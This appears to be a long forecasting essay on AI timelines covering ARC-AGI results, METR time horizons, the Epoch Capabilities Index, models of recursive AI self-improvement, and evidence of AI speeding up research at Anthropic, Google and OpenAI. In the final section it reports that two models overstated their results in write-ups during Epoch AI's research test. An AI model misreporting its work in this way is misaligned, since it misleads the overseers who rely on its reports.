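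Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies how brains learn, thinks language models lack the right way of learning. Experience keeps changing a person's brain, while a model with fixed weights has only its notes and the limited text it can process at once. Byrnes argues that imitation can't teach a model to overcome this. To predict the moves of a program that is teaching itself an unfamiliar game and has already played a million rounds, a network with fixed weights would somehow have to reproduce all that learning internally. Copying experts can therefore teach a model what they know today without giving it their ability to understand something new next year.

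One reply is that companies freeze the weights partly for commercial reasons. If a model learned separately at every customer's office, the developer would have to maintain thousands of versions, and each would lose what it had learned when the next model came out. Developers release new models every few months, so it is easier to put the lessons into those. Companies might stop freezing the weights if doing so lost them business.

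Byrnes doubts that developers can turn their present training methods into real continual learning. They would also need a model that learns efficiently. If a new employee picks up a task after 5 to 10 demonstrations, a model that needs a hundred times as many would require 500 to 1,000, which is more than most colleagues would be willing to give.

Byrnes's view still allows for an early date. He thinks the brain's learning method is fairly simple, which fits the small size of the genome, and that AI could become superintelligent soon after somebody works it out, without enormous amounts of hardware. A forecaster who agreed with him would expect little warning before superintelligence arrived.

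### Chollet's tests of learning something new

François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. By this definition, a model that has memorised a vast number of skills could do well on most tests without being very intelligent. *Future of AI*, in his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, gives the example of an image classifier that mistakes a leopard-print sofa for a leopard because its training data included no such sofa.

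In 2019 Chollet published ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. People usually need about 30 seconds. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the third version of the test, reports that language models without reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1. Models did well only when they began to reason before answering. Chollet was therefore right that larger training runs alone wouldn't be enough, but developers added reasoning within about five years, using the same kind of network.

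ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 with harder puzzles. That December, ARC Prize reported a top score of 37.6% for a commercial model. By November 2026 GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Some of this gain may come from training on similar puzzles, since developers can generate millions of them and check the solutions automatically. *ARC-AGI-3* gives evidence that models had at least seen the format. Google's Gemini 3 used the test's number code for colours in its reasoning, although nobody had told it the code or named the test.

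ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a handful of possible actions, but gets no instructions and isn't told how to win. The foundation deliberately made the private games used for scoring different from the public ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them finished on first exposure.

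Each level that the AI completes receives a score of

(human actions / AI actions)^2

with a cap slightly above the human level. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25%. Later levels count for more, so in a game of five levels the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
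| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The scoring makes this rise look more sudden than it was. Testers stop a model once it has used five times as many actions as humans need. A model that finished only the first level of every game, using all the actions allowed, would score 1/15 × (1/5)^2, or 0.27%. Finishing the first two levels with twice as many actions as humans would give 5%. A model can therefore make some early progress and still score under 1%.

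The models also play differently now. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes how Claude Opus 4.7 found that one action turned a container and another poured paint, but never worked out that it had to line up the container first to copy a picture. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about key combinations for the arcade game *Breakout*. Four months later, GPT-6 Astra kept compact notes on where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make in what order. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in the adapted setup it used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected humans to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games.

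In the standard setup, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes, while the adapted setup also keeps its private reasoning from earlier moves and summarises long histories. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* argues that the adapted setup matches how the company trains its models and how customers use them. ARC Prize replied that a shared setup without special settings makes comparisons fair, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports. Both positions are reasonable because they address different questions.

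The adapted result matters more for Byrnes's argument. Even at its lowest reasoning setting, Astra scored 96.7% when it could keep its history, compared with 62.7% at its highest setting in the standard setup. Its weights didn't change during a game, so a model can learn a good deal from its own recent experience without the kind of continual learning Byrnes has in mind. But the games are short, and people solve most of them within minutes, so we can't tell from this result whether the same methods would work over a year in a laboratory.

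The results are also awkward for a claim the foundation made in March. *ARC-AGI-3* argued that reasoning models can automate a field only if they already know a lot about it and can get exact feedback on their answers, whereas human reasoning doesn't depend on knowledge of a field in this way. But Astra succeeded in games designed to make prior knowledge useless. A sceptic can reply that the developers may have trained it on many similar games, which people outside the companies can't easily check. Specialised systems can certainly score well on these games. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a team called Tufa Labs won this year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, using a system that runs offline. Such a system could do well without being much use for anything else.

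Skill at the older puzzles doesn't guarantee skill at the newer games. In ARC Prize's table, Inkling 2 Small, a model from the company Thinking Machines, scores 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. People also remain much cheaper. Astra's score of 99.9% cost almost $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, while the human testers received around $13 per attempt before bonuses.

ARC Prize calls Astra a "step-function change" but doesn't consider it AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. That reasoning is fair, and the foundation had said before these results that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. Still, a forecaster who took the March 2026 scores as a sign that current designs can't handle novelty should have changed their mind by September.

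### How much delay a new design would mean

Many researchers appear to share these doubts. In a survey released in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Most of the 475 respondents were academics.

Respondents were asked about one method, not about a date, so someone could consistently answer "very unlikely" and still expect AGI by 2035 through another method. The answers also predate most of the progress in reasoning models, and it isn't clear whether training models to reason counts as scaling a current approach or as a new one. If it is new, the majority may have been right about scaling even though the next approach was already being developed.

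In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander doubts that AGI needs a new paradigm, but he mainly argues that needing one wouldn't delay it much. AI companies put most of their effort into scaling because scaling works. If it stopped working, they could all look for a replacement at once, with far more researchers, chips and money than anyone had at the time of the earlier breakthroughs.

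Recent ideas have spread quickly. Researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017, and *ARC-AGI-3* dates the dominance of scaling from 2019. Prompting models to write out their reasoning became popular in 2022, and OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024. Backpropagation, the method for working out how each weight in a network affects its error, took longer. It became well known in 1986, but deep networks didn't take over image recognition until 2012. Much of that time was spent waiting for faster chips and more data. A new design today would have both from the start, unless it needed a different kind of hardware or experience.

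These examples show how long an idea takes to spread once somebody has it, but not how long the next one will take to find, because a list of successful ideas leaves out everything researchers are still looking for. Many people already work on continual learning, which is an old problem, and LeCun and others have founded companies to pursue alternatives. Since the search has already begun, moving more people into it if scaling slowed might help less than Alexander expects.

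Some invented numbers show which part of the delay matters more. Suppose that superintelligence does need a new design, that researchers have the same chance of finding it each year from the end of 2026, and that turning it into a superintelligence then takes either four or eight years. The chance of superintelligence before 2050 is:

| Yearly chance of finding the design | Four years to develop it | Eight years to develop it |
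|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 14% |
| 5% | 62% | 54% |
| 15% | 95% | 91% |

The probability of superintelligence before 2050 depends almost entirely on the yearly chance of discovery, while doubling the development time lowers that probability by only a few percentage points. More research should raise the yearly chance, though probably not in proportion, since many people will try the same things and some experiments have to wait for the results of others. If ten times as much research tripled the yearly chance from 1% to 3%, the probability with four years of development would rise from 17% to 44%, which is still less likely than not. Current models are poor at inventing training methods, so for now most of the extra ideas would have to come from people.

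Alexander's argument therefore works well against someone who thinks AI needs one more advance like the transformer, but less well against someone who thinks the missing piece is like the problems researchers have failed to solve for decades. None of LeCun, Marcus and Byrnes has shown that it is that kind of problem. Researchers fairly quickly solved the problem Chollet identified in 2019, which is some reason to expect the same of the others, but it was also the one for which he had built a test with exact answers.

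## Measured trends in what AI can do

A test like Chollet's measures progress only until models get nearly everything right. ARC-AGI-2 was close to that point twenty months after it came out, and forecasters can't combine its scores with those of ARC-AGI-3 into one trend because the two tests share no unit. A high score may also mean little. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives the example of a reading test on which language models had passed humans by 2018, when they were still useless for most work. To track progress over many years, forecasters need a scale that outlasts any one test. They mostly use METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index.

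### How METR measures a time horizon

METR compares tasks from different tests by how long each one takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, combined 66 short software tasks with two sets of longer ones, some of which can take an expert eight hours.

METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a task's length is usually the geometric mean of these professionals' times on successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. For some tasks METR has no reliable times, so it uses an expert's estimate. The AI agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious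 runs for cheating.

Agents succeed less often as tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

P(success on a task of length *t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, because the formula gives one half when *t* equals *h*. The parameter β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% success rate.

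A model's 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. These figures imply a β of about 0.58, so each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by a third. If the curve holds at all task lengths, the model has a 31% chance of completing a 19-hour task and is 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person about seven seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

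A time horizon measures difficulty, so it doesn't show how long an agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person would. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems also don't make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

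### From one hour to 27

| METR's result published | Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 1 hour | – |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | – |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | – |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, early version | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |
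| November 2026 | Best public models, new tasks | up to 27 hours | – |

GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a horizon of about 30 seconds, according to Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). The horizon's long-run doubling time of about seven months then began to shorten. Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) put it at 3.6 months by November 2026.

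The pace probably quickened partly because developers expanded reinforcement learning very quickly from a small base. They can't keep expanding it that fast once it takes up a large part of their computing budget, so the seven-month figure remains a reasonable guess for the longer run.

METR has changed its tasks twice to keep up with the models. In January 2026 it raised the number of tasks longer than eight hours from 14 to 31, but it had timed people on only five of them (METR, 2026). Estimates for the best models became very imprecise. The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, a factor of 12, which equals more than a year of progress if the length doubles every four months. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, attributes the imprecision to the shortage of long tasks, guessed completion times for people, and Opus 4.6 having solved most of METR's tasks.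 When Mythos Preview came out, only 5 of METR's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and METR warned that any measurement above that length was unreliable.

The November figure of 27 hours comes from a harder set of tasks than the May figure, which was itself only a lower bound of "at least 16 hours." The doubling time of about eight months between the two is therefore unreliable. From March 2025 to November 2026, the rise from one hour to 27 implies a doubling about every 4.2 months.

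### What the tasks leave out

Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people and used tasks that hardly resemble real work. A computer scores every answer, no other people or agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce, and few tasks penalize mistakes.

If METR's figures for how long tasks take humans were all double the true values, correcting them would halve every time horizon but leave the doubling time the same. The trend would be wrong only if the error changed with the length of the task. That could happen because METR more often has to guess the times for long tasks, and the recent part of the curve depends on those guesses.

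The lack of realism is more serious, and METR largely agrees with Witkin about it. Its 2025 paper found that agents did worse on messier tasks. Later that year METR (2025) tested agents on 18 real issues from two large software projects. The projects' maintainers had taken 1.3 hours on average to resolve each issue. Agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests decide. METR has also found that horizons grow exponentially in other fields, but from very different starting points. It expects horizons to differ by several factors of ten across all economically valuable work.

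In November METR added tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. But on coding and optimisation, models now usually match or beat the skilled humans METR tested. The 27-hour figure applies only to tasks with checkable answers.

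### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI combines the scores from many benchmarks into one number for each model. Its index treats each benchmark *b* as having a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, and each model *m* as having a capability *C*:

expected score of *m* on *b* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*_*b* × (*C*_*m* − *D*_*b*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores at once. No model has to take every benchmark, because benchmarks that share some models link older benchmarks to newer ones. If a model scores 90% on one benchmark and 10% on another, the fit gives the second a higher difficulty, and a later model that does well on it gets a higher capability.

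Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year on its index since late 2024, much faster than before. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. A point has no natural meaning, but Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* cites a rule of thumb that about five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. By that rule, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months at 14 points a year and every 3.7 months at 16.4 points a year. Both are close to METR's own figures.

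This agreement is weaker evidence than two independent measurements would be. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose answers are harder to check. A fourth measure, WeirdML V2, on which models can't use outside tools, showed no comparable acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. In early 2025, the writer and careers adviser Benjamin Todd was unsure whether the faster trend would last. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he finds that it has.

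A thermometer has an interval scale, on which each extra degree means the same amount of extra heat. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI has this property. Benchmarks can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much, since a few more points may bring a trivial improvement or a decisive one. The same data can therefore look like steady or explosive growth. The time horizon rises ever more steeply when plotted in hours but in nearly a straight line when plotted in doublings, and neither plot measures intelligence.

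### Extending the line

A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year. The time horizon has to grow 74-fold to get from 27 hours to 2,000, which takes about 6.2 doublings. That growth would take 22 months, until late 2028, if each doubling takes 3.6 months, and 43 months, until mid-2030, if each takes seven.

An AI at that point would complete half of the year-long software projects in a test like METR's, if someone could write and score such projects. That ability might greatly change AI research, but it would not by itself be AGI.

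### Whether the line describes real work

According to Naam, agents inside AI companies reach 80% success on tasks about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. He used the capabilities index to estimate the same models' results on METR's benchmark, and got roughly six and nine hours, or 41 and 33 times longer. He had expected some gap because METR's human times come from people new to the task, and a specialist may be up to ten times faster. But he argues that this difference in speed can't fully explain the gap.

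Naam got the 16 minutes by raising OpenAI's own figure to allow for unclear or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November, reports that in October the company's agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. As a rough check, I fitted METR's kind of curve to these two results, using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of each range, and it also put the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes. The match is partly luck, since the curve has to extend far below two hours, but it supports the general size of Naam's figure.

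The same curve puts the 50% horizon at about 2.2 hours. METR's 27 hours is only 12 times longer, so at this success rate the gap is close to what the difference between newcomers and specialists could explain. The comparison is approximate because the models and tasks differ.

OpenAI's March figures, 23% and 13%, give horizons of 51 minutes at 50% success and 13 minutes at 80%. Over seven months, the 50% horizon grew about 2.6-fold, equivalent to doubling every five months. The 80% horizon barely changed, so agents got much better at long tasks but did not become reliable at short ones.

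The type of work helps explain this. Agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring a training run but 25% of the time when writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Agents still tend to fail at short tasks of a kind they do badly, however much their average horizon has grown. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to fix.

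Naam's claim that the gap is growing depends on the 80% horizon, which is very sensitive to small errors. On the rough curve, this horizon doubles about every 19 months. If the March success rate on the longer tasks had been 14% instead of 13%, the doubling time would be eight months, and at 12% the horizon would not have grown. Naam's monthly data from OpenAI is better evidence than two points, but Google's chart covers only one period, so it can't show whether the gap there is growing.

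Trends in agents' success rates are hard to interpret because the work people delegate can change. As agents improve, staff may give them harder and vaguer jobs, and iXBT reports that OpenAI itself warns of this. Success rates would then understate the agents' progress. But staff may also withhold jobs they expect an agent to do badly, in which case success rates would overstate what agents can do.

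Statements that leave out the success rate are even harder to compare. In September, OpenAI announced in the first *Research acceleration* report (2026) that it had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system that fits this description could still fail most tasks of four to eight hours, as OpenAI's agents did in October.

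For a date, the size of the gap matters much less than whether it keeps growing. A fixed 40-fold gap adds 5.3 doublings, or 19 months at the current pace:

| Starting point in late 2026 | Doubling time | 2,000 hours reached |
|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, 50% success: 27 hours | 3.6 months | Late 2028 |
| METR's tasks, 50% success: 27 hours | 7 months | Mid-2030 |
| 40 times shorter: 41 minutes | 3.6 months | Spring 2030 |
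| OpenAI's work, 50% success: 2.2 hours | 5 months | Late 2030 |
| OpenAI's work, 80% success: 16 minutes | 19 months | Around 2047 |

The last row is too uncertain to use as a forecast, but it shows what follows if Naam is right about growth. If benchmark results and real work are diverging, the benchmark trend can't date the automation of real work, and a forecaster would have to extrapolate the company data instead, which cover less than a year. For now, those data support a delay of a year or two relative to the benchmark more firmly than one of two decades, because the 50% figures are more reliable. However, a company that needs agents to work unsupervised will care more about the 80% figure, or an even higher one.

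### Where superintelligence would be on the curve

None of these trends shows which task length corresponds to AGI. Suppose one forecaster expects AGI when AI can do tasks that take a person one work month, and another when it can do tasks that take a thousand work years. Their thresholds differ by a factor of 12,000, or 13.6 doublings. Their dates would then be about four years apart if task length doubles every 3.6 months, and about eight years apart if it doubles every seven months. Both dates fall before 2050, provided that the trend continues and that AGI corresponds to some task length.

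Growth in AI time horizons may have to become faster than exponential. People who can do a month's work can generally do a year's, by keeping notes, learning as they go and asking for help. If an AI fully acquired those skills, there might be no task length at which it began to fail, and its time horizon would be infinite. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, but growth can if each doubling takes a fixed percentage less time than the one before. If the first doubling took 3.6 months and each later one took 10% less time than the last, the horizon would become infinite after 36 months. With a 20% reduction, it would take 18 months. METR found that a steady exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a curve of this kind, but those data came from models that could do an hour's work at most.

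Superintelligence is even harder to place on this scale, because the scale depends on how long tasks take people. Mathematicians have worked on the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years without proving it, so it has no human completion time, and the same is true of any other task that only a superintelligence could do. At the slower rate of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would double about 40 times by 2050, from 27 hours to 11 billion work years, and METR could never time a person on a task that long.

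## Evidence on whether AI speeds up its own development

People did most of the research behind the rise in AI time horizons. If AI takes over that research, past trends become a poor guide to the pace of future improvements. The effect should be largest after AGI, when AI could do all of the research. The step from AGI to superintelligence might then take months or decades. Someone who expects AGI in 2040 can't estimate the chance of superintelligence before 2050 without a view on which is more likely.

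### When a feedback loop speeds up and when it fades

I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion leaves out the possibility that each improvement is harder to find than the one before. Progress accelerates only if AI systems' ability to design their successors grows faster than the difficulty of the work.

Modern versions of the argument express this as a single number, *r*. Software efficiency is how much AI work a company gets from a given set of chips, and *r* is the number of times it doubles whenever the total research done so far doubles. Suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. To double efficiency, researchers must multiply the total research done by 2^(1/*r*). Once they succeed, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research goes twice as fast. Therefore

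time for a doubling = 2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1) × time for the previous doubling

If *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last. If the first takes six months, the second takes 5.3 months and the third 4.8, and the infinite series adds up to about 55 months. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the last, so progress keeps slowing.

| *r* | 5 doublings (32-fold gain) | 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 20 doublings (about a million-fold) |
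|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2 years | 3.1 years | 4.1 years |
| 1 | 2.5 years | 5 years | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 4.9 years | 27 years | about 550 years |

Software can't keep doubling in efficiency forever, so *r* must eventually fall, and the model describes a burst of progress that ends at some unknown limit. The number of doublings between AGI and superintelligence is also unknown. If it is ten and AGI arrives in 2030, superintelligence follows in 2033 with the highest of these values of *r* and in 2057 with the lowest.

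The model also assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research, and above all that they never run short of computing power for experiments. Researchers have to test their ideas, and they can't copy chips the way they copy software. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

speed of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

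With these exponents and a fixed set of chips, doubling the AI workforce makes research only 1.46 times as fast. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/*r* − 0.55) times as long as the last. If *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes 1.22 times as long, so the feedback loop that accelerated before now slows down. Progress would accelerate only if *r* exceeded 1.8. The true threshold may be lower, because more efficient software can also reduce the computing power that experiments need.

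Assuming a fixed number of chips is too pessimistic in another way, since companies keep buying more. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the computing power available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year. If that growth continued, progress would be rapid even with an *r* of 0.7, which is too low for progress to accelerate without more chips. Efficiency would settle into doubling every four months, or every eight if experiments need chips in the proportion that Greenblatt assumes.

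*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reaches a similar conclusion without estimating *r*. It multiplies the 2.5-fold yearly growth in computing power by a tenfold yearly gain in the efficiency of running models, so AI research effort grows about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows about 4%. If AI ever does as much research as all human researchers, it would be doing 25 times as much a year later. Developers could also use the gains to build smarter models instead of running more copies, and in some fields the best human researchers are hundreds of times more productive than colleagues with brains of about the same size.

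### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best evidence on whether such a loop has started comes from Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount and staff surveys. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

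Most of the evidence that METR could publish comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had reported 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that the company had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying pace hasn't changed.

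The estimate depends even more on the choice of method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Naam thinks that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors, which would help explain the lower figure. METR also says that it may have overestimated the change, partly because the early period was unusually slow and the index focuses on tasks that are easy to check. It may have underestimated the change because some growth rates had recently risen again, and because the index has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's effects in the real world.

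Readers can't check much of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to verify but said the details are commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). According to thezvi, the redactions imply that METR has a stronger case than it could publish. But METR says much of the removed evidence has several plausible interpretations, so counting it as extra support for the headline figure would be a mistake.

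METR compared the public risk report that Anthropic issued in August with the private version and other internal data, and judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic is about to sell shares, which might have given it a reason to exaggerate its progress instead. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

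### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR tentatively attributes "perhaps ≈80%" of the current acceleration in AI development to AI itself, as quoted by thezvi, with other causes playing a large part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI provides 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times the old rate. Most of the acceleration from AI would come from people working with it, since staff told METR that fully autonomous contributions were still the smaller part.

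METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. This weakens Todd's suggestion, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that the jump with Mythos might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic could not repeat. Reasoning models can't easily explain a change after October 2025. Epoch AI found that their scores rise two to three times as fast as those of other models, but the first ones came out during METR's baseline period.

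If AI really has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in steps. Progress comes partly from larger training runs and partly from better software. If each normally provides half and only software speeds up, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. Better software in turn requires both labour and experiments. If these matter equally, and computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, researchers need a ninefold increase in labour to make software progress three times as fast. The same assumptions give these results for other increases:

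| Increase in research labour | Speed of software progress | Overall speed of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

Cotra adds that faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost from AI has to keep growing to hold the new pace. She puts the boost at about 10 times, though this figure is very uncertain. It would be as if each researcher had ten working days for every day that passed outside. Giving each researcher nine assistants would achieve less, because ten people don't get ten times as much done as one.

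Her estimate is close to what Anthropic's employees believe. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal Slack polls, employees using the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. But METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and because a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the whole company, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains.

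Other measurements point to smaller gains. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of their work rose by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. Anthropic says that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that this almost certainly overstates the real gain. Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output if the code is as good and as concise as before, but some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree. By the table above, doubling labour would raise overall progress by about a fifth, far below METR's central estimate.

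Extra computing power could account for the gap. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but Tadepalli is writing about Anthropic's research compute. If AI lets researchers produce more ideas, the company has good reason to buy more chips to test them. With Greenblatt's exponents, making software progress three times as fast takes 7.4 times the labour if research compute stays on its old path, but only three times the labour if research compute also triples. Tadepalli concludes that in the second case AI's share of the acceleration is below 50%.

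According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano also think that Anthropic's inputs, such as its spending, grew fast enough to account for a large part of the speed-up, though they don't settle how big AI's share was. The dispute is partly about what counts as a cause, because a company might never have bought the extra chips if AI hadn't given it more ideas to test. Separating AI's contribution from that of other inputs still matters for a forecast, because an AI researcher is easy to copy once the software exists, whereas more research compute depends on factories, power and money.

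### What Google and OpenAI have measured

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). If AI had doubled the pace of research everywhere, the effect should have appeared there and at OpenAI too. AI wrote most of Google's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and investment in its organisation.

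In an interview published on 29 November, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). An executive's remark is weaker evidence than a measured index, although the October figures may not reflect the latest change.

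OpenAI's data show that AI is doing more of the research work. The success rate of OpenAI's agents on research tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October, though this doesn't measure how much sooner the research as a whole gets finished. OpenAI's capability index is more direct evidence of that. It has recently risen about 17% faster than Epoch AI's index has for the best models, but the two indexes are not identical, so this is at most a hint of acceleration. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express.

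Anthropic may have gained more because it uses AI differently, or its index may have risen faster because it had further to catch up. METR's estimate of 1.4, which includes other companies' models, is more consistent with the results from Google and OpenAI than its central estimate of 2.

### What AI can't yet do alone

The simple model with *r* assumes that AI does all the research, including choosing questions and inventing methods. Two tests from 2026 examined whether AI can do all of this.

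*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave models a problem that human researchers had recently solved by inventing a new training method. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not seen the human method, ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the problem, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

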